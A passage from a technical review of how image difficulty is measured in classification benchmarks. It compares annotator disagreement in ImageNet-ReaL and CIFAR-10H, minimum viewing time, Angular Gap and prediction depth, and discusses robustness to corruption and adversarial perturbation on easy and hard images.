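| Easy group | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard | Gap |
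|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen images and reviewed images without disagreement | 91.4% | 76% | 15.4 points |
| Only reviewed images without disagreement | 76% | 76% | None |

Leaving out the unseen images solves this problem, but then the remaining easy images are all ones that at least one model got wrong. They are probably harder for models than most images people agree on, so the gap between the groups may be too small. It is best to report results both with and without the unseen images.

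Beyer and colleagues thought it safe to keep the original label when all the models agreed with it. This is reasonable because an image that six varied models all classify correctly is probably fairly typical of its class, and people should find most such images easy too.

Singh and Pakrashi's counts for CIFAR-10H give this argument some support. At least one annotator dissented on 60% of the images where all eight classifiers agreed, compared with 85% of the rest. Annotators' slips probably make this difference look smaller than it is.

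Models can also agree because they have learned the same biases from the same labels. Even when six models all predict "desktop computer", the image may also show a monitor and a desk that annotators would have accepted as labels. Such images probably explain part of the difference between ReaL's and ReImageNet's counts of multi-label images.

Guo's figures imply that at most 9.6% of the unseen images have a wrong original label by ReImageNet's standard, not counting any on which its annotators were unsure. All of the unseen images' original labels count as correct in ReaL, so any that count as wrong in ReImageNet must belong to the 2,402 images whose labels count as wrong only in ReImageNet. The true share is probably much lower, since many of those 2,402 must be images that ReaL's annotators reviewed. The figures don't measure how many of the unseen images people would have disagreed about.

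The way to settle the question is to annotate a random sample of them. A thousand images would be enough for a useful estimate: if people disagreed on 15%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 13% to 17%. The researcher should:

- ask ReaL's question and collect five answers per label;
- add plausible alternatives to the original label, since there is little to disagree about if it is the only one on the list;
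- mix in images that annotators reviewed in 2020, to check whether the new annotators are stricter or more careless than the old ones.

If annotators disagreed on the unseen images hardly more than accidental errors would explain, it would be reasonable to call those images easy. If they disagreed nearly as much as they did on the reviewed images, a zero in ReaL-H would be very weak evidence that an image is easy.

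A partial check that takes less work is already possible, because the refined annotations from Tsipras and colleagues are public. They chose their 10,000 images without regard to whether models agreed, so about 5,000 of them should be images that ReaL's annotators never saw. Someone could compare how often people chose a different main label in each half, although the question isn't the same as ReaL's.

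### A review procedure

A researcher can't examine every image in a hard group of several thousand, but can manage a sample of 300 hard images and 100 easy ones. The sample needs easy images for comparison, because clear objects with overlapping labels may be just as common among the easy images as among the hard ones.

1. Draw the images at random from each group, and mix them so that the reviewers don't know which group an image came from.
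2. Have two people review each image separately. They should see the definitions of all plausible classes, but not the votes or any model's prediction.
3. Ask them to list every class that fits, look up anything unfamiliar, and say whether they could decide.
4. Reveal the annotators' individual answers, and have each reviewer choose a cause from the table below. If several apply, they should take the first one that is enough to explain the disagreement.
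5. Let the reviewers discuss the images on which they differ, and send species they can't identify to a specialist.

The experts in Northcutt and colleagues' study worked similarly, agreeing on 77% of the images at first and settling the rest together. At their average of 67 seconds per image, two people each reviewing 400 images would need about 15 hours in total.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
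| Careless answers: the image is clear and the dissenting votes are implausible | Drop unreliable annotators, recalculate the score, and move the image if it falls below the cut-off |
| Label error: the original label fits nothing in the image | Correct the label, and keep the image in the hard group only if people also disagree about what it shows |
| Overlapping classes: the competing labels fit the same object | Merge the classes or accept both, then recalculate the score |
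| Several objects: the competing labels fit different, clearly visible objects | Take the image out of the hard group, and accept any of the labels |
| Too little knowledge: a specialist or reference work settles the matter | Put the image in a separate group, and use the specialist's label instead of the vote shares |
| Too little detail: nobody can settle the matter | Keep the image in the hard group, and use the human label distribution |
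| No class fits, or the cause remains unclear | Leave the image out of the accuracy figures, and report how many there are |

Guo tested whether two strong models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, could do the whole job, counting an image as mislabelled if both models rejected its label. On random ImageNet images, they found 47% of the wrong labels, and 68% of the labels they rejected were wrong. They did better on images that classifiers had failed on. Pang, Tan and colleagues (2025) report in *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* that older models rarely answered "none" when no label on a list fitted; one, for example, chose "reel" for a porcupine. For now, models are more useful for suggesting labels that the reviewers overlooked, after the reviewers have given their own answers.

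The results also depend on how a researcher applies the corrections. Guo rescored half of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that a CLIP model couldn't classify at any zoom level. Adding ReImageNet's labels to the accepted answers raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%, but this method still gave the model credit for naming things that weren't there. Accepting only ReImageNet's labels, on the images that show an ImageNet class, raised accuracy from 64.3% to 65.3%.

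The researcher should correct the labels in both groups by the same rule, since correcting only the hard images would raise their accuracy and artificially shrink the gap. The ReImageNet labels allow this on ImageNet without further annotation. In other datasets, the researcher can at least use the sample to estimate how much of the hard group is affected. If 60 of the 300 hard images show several clear objects, the share in the whole group is probably between 15% and 25%, and the researcher can calculate how much the accuracy gap would change if models got all those images right.

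## Comparing human disagreement with other measures of difficulty

The images that annotators disagree on aren't necessarily the ones that models misclassify, and other measures of difficulty may identify a different set. If a group of hard images comes from disagreement scores, it helps to know how much the group would change under another measure.

Singh and Pakrashi found that annotators disagreed most about deer and cats in CIFAR-10H. Ranking the classes by disagreement gave the same order for the study's eight classifiers as for the annotators. But all eight classifiers agreed on most of the individual images that divided people, and the classifiers were nearly always right.

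The classifiers did worse on FER+, a set of face photographs, each labeled for expression by up to ten annotators. Annotators disagreed on 2,571 of the test images. The classifiers were unanimous on 1,195 of these and wrong on about 9% of them. They were divided on the other 1,376, and on 36% of those images most of the classifiers were wrong. Images that divided the annotators therefore led to frequent errors mainly when the classifiers also disagreed with each other.

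People and current models also get different questions wrong. *HumanVQA* (2026) compares them on questions about images rather than on classification. Gemini-3.8-Flash, a Google model, missed 28 questions that people got right, while each model tested correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that people missed.

### Images that all models get right or wrong

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, sorted ImageNet's 50,000 validation images by how many models classified them correctly. They started with thirteen networks, mostly copies of one small classifier, each with a single training choice changed, such as the learning rate or the order of the training images. All thirteen were right on 48.2% of the images and all thirteen were wrong on 14.3%.

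Chance can't explain this. The networks averaged 69% accuracy, so if all images were equally hard and the networks erred independently, all thirteen would be right on only about 0.8% of the images (0.69¹³) and all wrong on practically none.

The researchers then repeated the count with eleven models chosen to be as different as possible, including CLIP, a recurrent network and a network that sees only small patches of the image. This time they allowed one exception per image:

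| Group | Definition | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| "Trivial" | At most one model is wrong | 46.0% |
| "Impossible" | At most one model is right | 11.5% |
| In between | All other images | 42.5% |

To compare two models at a time, Meding and colleagues used error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. Two models with 70% accuracy would agree on 58% of images by chance. Among the first set of networks, κ was around 0.7, which means such a pair would agree on about 87% of images. Without the trivial and impossible images, κ fell close to zero for many pairs.

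They take this as evidence that the models really differ and that the many very easy and very hard images had hidden the differences. But some of the fall is automatic. With only two models, removing the images that both get right or both get wrong would leave only disagreements. With eleven or thirteen models, the effect is weaker but in the same direction.

The impossible group also depends on which models a researcher includes. The images that all of Guo's 66 classifiers got wrong, many of them mislabelled, make up only 3.8% of the validation set. Meding and colleagues thought label errors played a minor role, but they used an automatic method that finds only some of these errors.

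### What people can tell about the two extremes

Meding and colleagues showed nine people 149 pairs of images. Each pair had one image that all the networks got right and one that they all got wrong, and the participants had to say which image would be easier for a network. They were right 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, with individual scores from 72% to 89%. Two of the nine knew nothing about this kind of research.

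People evidently have some sense of what makes an image hard for a model. But the pairs came from the two extremes of difficulty, so the task was easier than ranking ordinary images. The participants also didn't label the images, so their success doesn't show that they would have disagreed about what the impossible images contain.

In a second experiment, eight people answered questions about 300 images, 100 from each group. The models' accuracy varied with the answers:

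| Participants' answer | Average model accuracy |
|---|---|
| The image has a clear main category | 64% |
| It may have one | 44% |
| It has none | 37% |
| The objects appear in a normal way | 61% |
| Their presentation is slightly odd | 55% |
| It is very odd | 34% |

The models also did worse on images with more object categories, with a correlation of −0.37. This is probably due in part to scoring, because Meding and colleagues scored answers against the original labels. Tsipras and colleagues found that the penalty for having several objects almost disappears when the label of any object in the image is accepted. The effect of odd presentation is harder to explain by scoring, because the correct label for a chair is the same when the chair is upside down.

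### Whether disagreement explains the images in between

Meding and colleagues used two sets of human answers to test a reviewer's suggestion that models might disagree on images of intermediate difficulty because the labels are ambiguous.

In Northcutt and colleagues' check of possible label errors, five people looked at each flagged image. At least one of them dissented on 1,945 of the 21,248 in-between images, or 9%. The rate for the whole validation set was 8.8%, so the in-between images didn't look unusually ambiguous by this measure.

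This is weak evidence, because the calculation treats every unflagged image as unambiguous. The overall rate also mixes trivial images, where ambiguity is presumably rare, with impossible ones, where it is presumably common. If ambiguity rose steadily from trivial to impossible images, one would expect a rate of 9% for the images in between.

The second set came from a 2021 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, in which four observers classified 607 of the in-between images. All four agreed on 513 of them, or 85%. If each observer misclassified 2% of perfectly clear images, all four would agree on about 92% of them, so with 85% agreement, only a modest number of the images could be contested.

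However, Mayo and colleagues describe that experiment as a choice between 16 classes after a 200-millisecond view. The result shows that people can usually name the broad category of an image that divides models, but it doesn't rule out disagreement over the exact ImageNet class. Four people can agree that an image shows a dog and still disagree about which of ImageNet's terriers it is. Meding and colleagues also give no figure for the trivial and impossible images, so it isn't clear whether 85% is high or low.

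### How long people need to see an image

Minimum viewing time, the measure that Mayo and colleagues introduced, doesn't depend on people giving different answers. The experiment worked as follows:

1. The researchers took 2,500 images each from ImageNet and ObjectNet, covering fifty kinds of household object that are hard to confuse with one another. They cropped each image around the object.
2. A participant looked at a cross for half a second, then saw the image for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds.
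3. A scrambled pattern replaced the image for half a second, to stop the participant from processing it further.
4. The participant chose one of the fifty classes, with no time limit.

Seven people saw each image at each duration, and nobody saw the same image twice. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which more than half of the participants recognized it. After dropping 229 faulty images, the researchers had 200,382 answers for 4,771 images.

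Seven people per duration is enough to compare the difficulty of groups of images but not to measure each image's difficulty precisely. If 60% of people could recognize an image at 50 milliseconds, a group of seven would reach the required majority only 71% of the time. The other 29% of the time, the image would seem harder than it is.

Apparently only 11% of the ImageNet images tested and 14% of the ObjectNet images needed a 10-second look. The published accuracies for these images are all multiples of 1/249 for ImageNet and 1/345 for ObjectNet, which implies groups of 249 and 345 images. The similarity between the two percentages is surprising because ObjectNet's creators set out to avoid the typical views and backgrounds of web photographs. A small trial with COCO, another collection of web photographs, gave a similar result.

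Mayo and colleagues suspect that labelling itself removes hard images, because several annotators voting quickly tend to reject anything they can't identify at once. Their own design may also have removed some difficulty, since cropping reduces clutter and recognizing distinct household objects doesn't require knowing snake species or terrier breeds. They therefore found that individual objects in these datasets are mostly easy to see, which doesn't mean that ImageNet as a whole is easy to label.

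How much accuracy models lost as the necessary viewing time rose depended on the model and the dataset. These are the accuracies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, and one of the largest CLIP models:

| Minimum viewing time | ResNet-50, ImageNet | CLIP, ImageNet | ResNet-50, ObjectNet | CLIP, ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 ms | 94.4% | 98.1% | 80.3% | 96.6% |
| 50 ms | 95.5% | 96.9% | 79.7% | 94.2% |
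| 100 ms | 85.2% | 91.5% | 62.9% | 91.1% |
| 150 ms | 84.7% | 92.6% | 53.3% | 85.2% |
| 250 ms | 79.6% | 89.2% | 44.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 s | 64.7% | 73.9% | 27.0% | 70.1% |

The 64.7% in the bottom row is based on 249 images and has a standard error of about 3 points, so the drop from 94.4% is far too large to be due to chance.

### Slow to recognize or open to dispute

CIFAR-10H's annotators could look at each image for as long as they liked, and under those conditions disagreement can measure difficulty very differently from minimum viewing time. For example, people might need two seconds to recognize a spatula half hidden in a drawer but then all give the same answer. The image would have a long minimum viewing time and a disagreement score of zero. Mayo and colleagues' laboratory participants answered almost perfectly after ten seconds, so a disagreement score based on those answers would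 have been close to zero for nearly every image, including those hardest for ResNet-50.

Looking longer at a blurry animal that could be a cat or a dog doesn't help people identify it, so the image may have no minimum viewing time. With overlapping classes such as "laptop" and "notebook", people might recognize the object in a fraction of a second but never give either label a majority.

Viewing time therefore works best as a measure of difficulty for images with one right answer, while disagreement works best for finding images without one. A model's low accuracy also means something different for these two kinds of image, because a model that misses the spatula has failed to see something people can see, but the answer "dog" for the blurry animal may be reasonable.

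Researchers can also simply ask people which images are harder. In *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?* (2025), participants saw two computer-generated images at a time and chose the one that was more difficult to recognize. The study converted their choices into a score λ for each image, using the formula

P(image i seems harder than image j) = e^λᵢ / (e^λᵢ + e^λⱼ)

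If one image scores a point higher than another, about 73% of people should choose it as harder. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.883 with the images' three intended difficulty levels. However, the levels were deliberately far apart, and real photographs would probably be harder to rank.

### Angular Gap

Human labels are expensive, so many researchers estimate difficulty from a model instead. Angular Gap (Peng, Islam and Tu, 2022) measures how close the model comes to mistaking an image for another class.

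Near the end of a network, a long list of numbers represents the image, and another list of the same length represents each class. Each list defines a direction in space. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles, so it works as a measure of similarity. The score is

Angular Gap = similarity to the original label's class − highest similarity to any other class

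A clear truck might have a similarity of 0.85 to "truck" and 0.20 to "automobile", for a gap of 0.65. The blurry animal might have 0.62 for "cat" and 0.58 for "dog", for a gap of 0.04. If its original label were "dog", the gap would be −0.04, and the network would misclassify it. Small and negative gaps therefore mark hard images. Peng and colleagues also tried adjusting the similarities after training, using either one correction for all classes or a separate one for each.

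They compared several measures with the share of annotators who had chosen the original label. They did this for CIFAR-10H and for ImageNetV2, a newer test set for ImageNet's classes:

| Measure | What makes an image hard | Correlation, CIFAR-10H | Correlation, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting events | During training, the network often goes from right to wrong on it | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| Maximum confidence | The top prediction has a low probability | 0.266 | 0.273 |
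| Prediction depth | The network settles on its answer in a late layer | 0.290 | 0.308 |
| C-score | Networks trained without the image often get it wrong | 0.316 | Not reported |
| Angular visual hardness, one correction | The angle to its own class is large relative to all the angles together | 0.376 | 0.377 |
| Angular Gap, correction per class | It is nearly as close to another class as to its own | 0.384 | 0.382 |

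Angular Gap's correlation on CIFAR-10H was 0.378 without any correction, so the correction adds very little. Angular Gap also correlates only slightly better than angular visual hardness, an older measure.

The forgetting correlation reported for ImageNetV2 looks unreliable. It is identical to the one for CIFAR-10H, and its p-value of 0.048 is far too high for a correlation of that size across 10,000 images.

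Even at the highest of these correlations, 0.384, one ranking accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the other. Accidental clicks probably lower the correlation more than ties do, since they determine the order of most of the clear images. Ties among the 35.7% of CIFAR-10H images with unanimous labels can't be the main reason for the low correlation, because they would reduce the highest possible value only to about 0.98.

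Mislabelled images push the correlation the other way, since annotators reject the label and the network gives the image a negative gap.

### Following an image through a network's layers

A deep network processes an image in successive layers, and some images need more of them than others. Meng and colleagues measured this with prediction depth. At each layer, they found the training images that the network represented most similarly to the test image and took a vote of their class labels. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every vote matches the network's final prediction. If the votes at five successive layers are bird, cat, dog, cat and cat, and the final prediction is cat, the prediction depth is four.

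*Anatomy of a failure* (2026) instead defines the measure as the first layer at which the neighbours' vote is correct. The two definitions can give very different results when the final prediction is wrong, so papers may use the same name for different measures.

For every CIFAR-10 test image, Meng and colleagues compared prediction depth with the level of disagreement with the original label in CIFAR-10H and with the share of the image's nearest neighbours, judged by raw pixels, that belonged to a different class. Their software lets a user select any combination of the three scores.

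Most of the images that were easy by all three scores were airplanes and ships, but the classifier still got some of the easy images wrong. It labelled a truck without a cabin as a ship, and reached that prediction in a very early layer. A low prediction depth therefore means that the network reached its prediction early, whether or not the prediction was correct. Other mistakes seemed to come from colour. The classifier labelled a ship with a red stripe as a truck, perhaps because red is more common on trucks in the training set.

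The researchers say these explanations for individual images need further testing. They don't report how strongly prediction depth correlates with disagreement, but Peng and colleagues' figure of 0.290 for CIFAR-10H suggests that the link is weak.

Meng and colleagues also suggest how to interpret each combination of scores. If an image is hard for people and its pixels resemble those of other classes, they think a model's correct prediction is probably due to luck or overfitting. That seems too pessimistic for classes such as dog breeds, which a model may classify more accurately than the annotators do.

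Prediction depth seems to correlate more closely with the time people need than with the answers they give. Mayo and colleagues found that a network's predictions settled in later layers for images with longer minimum viewing times. The network also began classifying these images correctly later in training, and smaller adversarial changes made it misclassify them. In a task about three-dimensional shapes, *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) also found that people took longer to answer correctly when a model needed more layers.

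But these measures are far from replacing people. Mayo and colleagues used all three to predict whether an image's viewing time was short, medium or long, and were right 47.7% of the time. If the three groups were equally common, guessing would be right 33% of the time. Two of the measures, prediction depth and one based on how early the network learns an image, were informative only for images that the network classified correctly.

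### Several measures on the same images

With CIFAR-10H's reaction times, researchers can compare two human measures directly. Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, did this for all 10,000 images and added a third measure from a network. Their network goes over each image in up to five steps, and its training penalizes it for relying on later steps. The more it relies on them for an image, the more "time" it uses. The researchers averaged this over 100 trained copies and found these rank correlations:

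| Measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Human reaction time and entropy of the votes | 0.565 |
| Human reaction time and network time | 0.299 |
| Entropy of the votes and network time | 0.156 |

People were slower on the images they disagreed about, as one would expect if the disagreement partly reflects real doubt. But the network's time was more closely related to how long people took than to how much they disagreed.

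Butkus and colleagues then asked how much of the link between the two times remains once entropy is taken into account. The standard formula gives

(0.299 − 0.565 × 0.156) / √((1 − 0.565²)(1 − 0.156²)) ≈ 0.26

so most of it remains. The link also held for the 3,565 unanimous images, with a correlation of 0.213. Some of these images took people longer than others, and the network tended to use more time on the same ones. An easy group made up of unanimous images therefore still contains differences in difficulty that the votes can't reveal.

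Reaction time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. People typically took one to two seconds per image, and the researchers think finding the right class name and moving the mouse could account for about one second of that. Their networks were also fairly small, with an accuracy below 90%.

Measures taken from models tend to agree more with one another than with people. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, measured how similarly a range of models represent each image internally. The models' representations were most alike for typical examples of a class and for images to which more models gave the same label. But they found no significant link between this similarity and how memorable, nameable or recognizable images in another collection were to people. The result for recognizability is more relevant here, because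 memorability isn't really a kind of difficulty.

### Choosing a measure

Models were used to sort images into Meding and colleagues' groups and to select the images that ImageNet-ReaL's annotators never saw. Both uses are equally circular when the same models are being tested. Model-based scores also change as models improve, which is one reason Mayo and colleagues prefer a human measure.

Averaging several measures isn't always an improvement. *Anatomy of a failure* combines prediction depth with scores from the training process, on the grounds that each captures a different aspect of difficulty. This may give a steadier ranking, but the combined score doesn't separate mislabelled images from unusual ones. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) points out that training scores can also be high because an example is rare and the model has to memorize it.

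For CIFAR-10H, a sensible combination is to use the votes to find contested images and reaction times to rank the unanimous ones. Other projects may need a different measure:

| Measure | What it needs | What it captures | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator disagreement | Many independent answers per image | Whether people give different answers | Finding ambiguous images, or judging a model's probabilities |
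| Reaction time | Timed answers from many people | Hesitation, even when everyone agrees | Ranking images with few or no dissenting votes |
| Minimum viewing time | Controlled image flashes, about 42 people per image and one right answer | How quickly people can recognize an object | Comparing human and machine recognition of clear objects |
| Pairwise comparison | People who judge which of two images is harder | How difficult images seem | Checking a planned range of difficulty |
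| Agreement among models | Labels and predictions from many different models | Failures and successes that models share | Finding images that separate models, or possible label errors |
| Angular Gap | One trained network and a label for each image | How close an image is to another class | Ranking a large dataset that has no human answers |
| Prediction depth | Access to a network's layers and its training images | How late the network settles on an answer | Investigating why a particular network fails |
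| Forgetting events | Predictions saved throughout training | How unstable the network's learning of an image is | Selecting or removing training images |

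## Measuring robustness on easy and hard images

Models usually do worse on images that annotators disagree about, even when the images are unaltered. A low score on corrupted hard images is therefore weak evidence about robustness. Robustness should be judged by how much accuracy models lose on easy images and on hard images when the images are altered, and there are several reasonable ways to measure that loss.

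### Measuring the loss in each group

1. Form the easy and hard groups from votes on the unaltered images, and measure the model's accuracy on each. This is its clean accuracy.
2. Corrupt every image in the same ways, such as noise, blur and frost, at the same strengths. Measure accuracy on each group again.
3. Run the same adversarial attack on every image, with the same limit on how far it can change each pixel.
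4. Collect images of the same classes from a new source, ask people the original question about them, and divide them at the same cut-off. Measure accuracy on each group.
5. For each kind of change, calculate the drop in percentage points and as a share of clean accuracy.

Corrupted copies can stay in the same easy or hard group as the original image, but new photographs need their own annotator votes. Collecting those votes makes the fourth step the most expensive.

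The two calculations in the last step can rank the groups differently. Take an invented model tested under blur:

| | Easy group | Hard group |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 98% | 70% |
| Accuracy under blur | 78% | 52% |
| Drop in percentage points | 20 | 18 |
| Drop relative to clean accuracy | 20.4% | 25.7% |

Blur lowers the model's accuracy by more percentage points in the easy group, but by a larger proportion in the hard group. The drop in percentage points measures how many extra mistakes blur causes per hundred images. The relative drop is better for judging how fragile the correct answers were, though it can understate that fragility if blur also turns some wrong answers into right ones.

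Pairing the predictions for each image before and after it is perturbed shows how many correct answers the model loses, which the drop in accuracy can understate. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* that this drop is the share of images that become wrong minus the share that become right. Suppose a model initially classifies 70 of 100 hard images correctly, then 22 become wrong and 4 become right. Its accuracy drops by 18 points, but it has lost 22 of its 70 correct answers, or 31%. More of these lucky corrections are possible in hard groups because the model starts with more wrong answers there.

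A bigger drop in the hard group also doesn't have to mean that the change affected those images more. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, describe a simple model in which each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and

P(correct) = Φ(skill − difficulty)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Suppose all the images within a group are equally difficult, and a corruption raises the difficulty of every image in both groups by 0.5. Accuracy then falls from 98% to 94% in the easy group and from 70% to 51% in the hard group. The corruption did the same thing to both groups, but one lost 4 points and the other 19, because the easy images had a wide margin to spare.

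Applying the inverse of Φ to the accuracies puts them on the probit scale, where an equal push produces an equal drop. On that scale, the blur in the table lowers the easy group's accuracy by 1.28 and the hard group's by only 0.47. No scale is right for every purpose, so a report should always give the accuracies themselves, from which readers can calculate any of these drops.

### Corruption: little direct evidence

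Few published studies, if any, report accuracy under corruption separately for images that people agree on and images that they disagree on. CIFAR-10-C contains corrupted copies of the CIFAR-10 test images, so researchers could make this comparison by matching those copies to the votes in CIFAR-10H, without recruiting new annotators.

The closest studies group images by something other than annotator disagreement. *On Evaluation of Vision Datasets and Models using Human Competency Frameworks* (2024) covers ImageNet images with 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths, but it estimates difficulty from models' answers. That is circular if the question is whether models are less robust on images that people find hard.

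*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) compares robustness across the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Cats were the most vulnerable class under adversarial attack, and dogs were the most vulnerable under most corruptions. Annotators often confuse these two classes, so the result fits the idea that models are less robust on images that annotators disagree about. But deer weren't the most vulnerable class in either case, even though annotators disagree about them roughly as much as they do about cats.

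The same study gives a good reason to match the groups by class. Under one kind of noise, the classifier was far more accurate on frogs than on any other class, apparently because it labelled many noisy images as frogs regardless of what they showed. A group with many frogs would therefore look robust to that noise, however much people had disagreed about its images.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues' study suggests a more practical test. They wanted to predict which images a model would get wrong after someone displayed or printed them and photographed the result. For each of 44 classifiers, they took the images it got right and ranked them by how much probability it kept on the correct class under synthetic corruption. The 20% that kept the least contained 67% of the failures on mildly degraded photographs of screens and 45% of those on prints. When they ranked the images by the classifier's confidence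 on the clean image instead, the lowest 20% contained 58% and 36%.

A researcher could rank the same images by annotator disagreement. A random ranking would put 20% of the failures in the top fifth, so a share well above that would show that disagreement predicts fragility. Disagreement would be useful in practice only if combining it with the model's confidence predicted failures better than confidence alone, since confidence requires no extra data collection.

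Annotators voted on the unaltered images, so their votes may not apply after strong corruption. A horse that everyone recognizes in a sharp picture may be unrecognizable under heavy blur. A model shouldn't lose credit for failing on such an image, at least if the goal is to match human vision. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) therefore tests people on corrupted images too. The gap between people and networks was larger than earlier work had found, especially for blur, so people can still recognize many of the corrupted images that models get wrong.

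### Label uncertainty and adversarial attacks

There is better evidence for adversarial attacks. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, used CIFAR-10H to ask whether the images that defeat classifiers are also unclear to people. They gave each image a score called label uncertainty:

label uncertainty = 1 − p(original label) + the largest p(any other class)

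where p is the share of annotators' votes. The score runs from 0 to 2. It is 1 when the original label ties with its strongest rival, and above 1 when another class has more votes. For an image with 51 votes:

| Votes | Label uncertainty |
|---|---|
| All for the original label | 0 |
| 40 for the original label, 11 scattered over all nine others | 0.255 |
| 40 for the original label, 8 and 3 for two others | 0.373 |
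| 26 for the original label, 25 for one other | 0.980 |
| All for one other class | 2 |

Unlike entropy, label uncertainty is higher when dissenting annotators choose the same class than when they choose different ones, so it is less sensitive to careless clicks. Its weakness is that it is highest for images whose original label is wrong, even if all the annotators agree on what the images show.

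Zhang and Evans found that the images misclassified by leading models trained to resist attacks had an average label uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set. More accurate classifiers also tended to make their errors on images with more uncertain labels.

The misclassified images are therefore less clear to people than typical images, but an average label uncertainty of 0.2 is still low. An image would have that value if five of 51 annotators chose the same wrong class. Label errors may explain much of the difference. Guo reports that the majority label differs from the original one on about 80 CIFAR-10 test images. If a model has a 10% error rate, or 1,000 images, and all 80 of these are counted as errors with an average label uncertainty of 1.5, they alone would contribute 0.12 to the average.

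(One figure in the paper looks like a mistake. It puts about 2% of the images above 0.7 but "some 400", or 4%, above 1.2. Every image above 1.2 has a majority label that differs from the original, so Guo's count also rules out 400. A figure of 40 would fit.)

### How robust a classifier could be

Zhang and Evans wanted to estimate intrinsic robustness, the highest accuracy under attack that any classifier of a certain kind could achieve. The argument starts from the fact that real classifiers make some errors even without an attack:

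1. Assume that the classifier gets at least 8% of images wrong.
2. An attacker can also defeat it on any image close enough to one of those errors, by moving the image into the region where the classifier fails.
3. Look for the region that contains 8% of images and has as few others as possible within the attacker's reach.
4. The share of images outside both the region and its surroundings is the highest possible accuracy under attack.

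Earlier estimates of the highest achievable robust accuracy allowed the errors to be anywhere, including among clear images far from any other class. For attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255, this gave a ceiling of about 90%. When Zhang and Evans required the misclassified region to have an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17, similar to that of real classifiers' errors, the estimated ceiling fell to about 82%. The best model at the time had a robust accuracy of 66%.

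This suggests that unclear images account for part of the gap between 66% and perfect robustness. The estimated ceiling of 82% applies only to classifiers with at least 8% clean errors and the assumed level of label uncertainty. The true ceiling could be higher, because the search for the best region used a shortcut that may have missed a better one. A better classifier might close the 16-point gap between the best model and the estimated ceiling.

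### What the gains from abstaining imply

A classifier could also decline to answer when an image is unclear. Zhang and Evans tested this on an attack-resistant model by removing the 2% of images with label uncertainty above 0.7. Accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.3% on clean images and from 59.5% to 60.4% under attack. Removing 2% of the images could have raised accuracy under attack to at most 60.7%, if the model had failed on every removed image.

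The gains are small because the group is small, but they imply a large difference between the groups. Subtracting the remaining images' correct answers from the total gives the approximate results on the removed ones:

| | Clean | Under attack | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain 2% | about 60% | about 15% | about 45 | about 75% |
| Other 98% | 90.3% | 60.4% | 29.9 | 33% |

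Because the published figures are rounded, each accuracy in the top row could be off by about 5 points in either direction. The uncertain group would still have the larger drop by both measures, but on the probit scale, rounding alone could eliminate the difference.

Label errors also make the top row harder to interpret. Any image whose majority label differs from the original one has a label uncertainty above 1, so Guo's roughly 80 images should all be among these 200. A model that agreed with the human majority on every image would score only about 60% on this group, the same as the attacked model scored on clean images. The attacked model's low clean accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the images were difficult for it. Its loss of three quarters of its correct answers under attack is better evidence, and it fits Mayo and colleagues' finding that smaller adversarial changes fool a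 network on images people need longer to recognize.

Abstaining in this way relies on about fifty people having already looked at the image, so it isn't a usable defence. Zhang and Evans tried replacing the votes with confident learning, which finds suspicious labels from a model's predictions, but the images it flagged didn't match the ones people considered mislabelled.

### Training on annotators' disagreement

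CIFAR-10H was created to make classifiers more robust, not to sort test images. Peterson and colleagues thought that a classifier would do better on unfamiliar images if it learned which classes people find similar. To test this, they trained eight network designs, each once on one-hot labels and once on human label distributions.

Only the CIFAR-10 test images had human label distributions, so the researchers trained on those and tested on the 50,000 training images. In each of ten runs, they trained on 9,000 of the 10,000 test images, leaving out a different tenth. Accuracy was well below the usual level for CIFAR-10 because the training set was small.

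They also tested the networks on images increasingly unlike the training data. The closest were two versions of CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 new images that Recht and colleagues had selected from CIFAR-10's original source. The next set contained 210,000 shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. The most distant set, ImageNet-Far, used related classes instead, such as gazelles for "deer" and zebras for "horse".

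Training on human label distributions raised accuracy for every design on every test set. The average results on the nearest and most distant sets were:

| Test images | One-hot labels | Human label distributions | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 1.0 point | 6% |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.0 points | 4% |

The gain in percentage points grew as the images became less familiar, which Peterson and colleagues emphasize, but the new labels removed a smaller share of the errors on ImageNet-Far than on CIFAR-10.

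The effect on confidence was larger. Networks trained on human label distributions were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. The researchers measured this partly with cross-entropy, which here is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the original label. On ImageNet-Far, cross-entropy fell from 2.9 to 1.8, equivalent to raising a typical p from about 6% to 17%.

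A second experiment tested whether the labels had to describe individual images. The researchers trained the networks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 training set, then trained them further on the test images with one of several kinds of label. One was mixup, which blends pairs of images and their one-hot labels. Another gave every image in a class the same soft label, such as the average human label distribution for all cats. Averaging the published cross-entropies over the eight designs gives:

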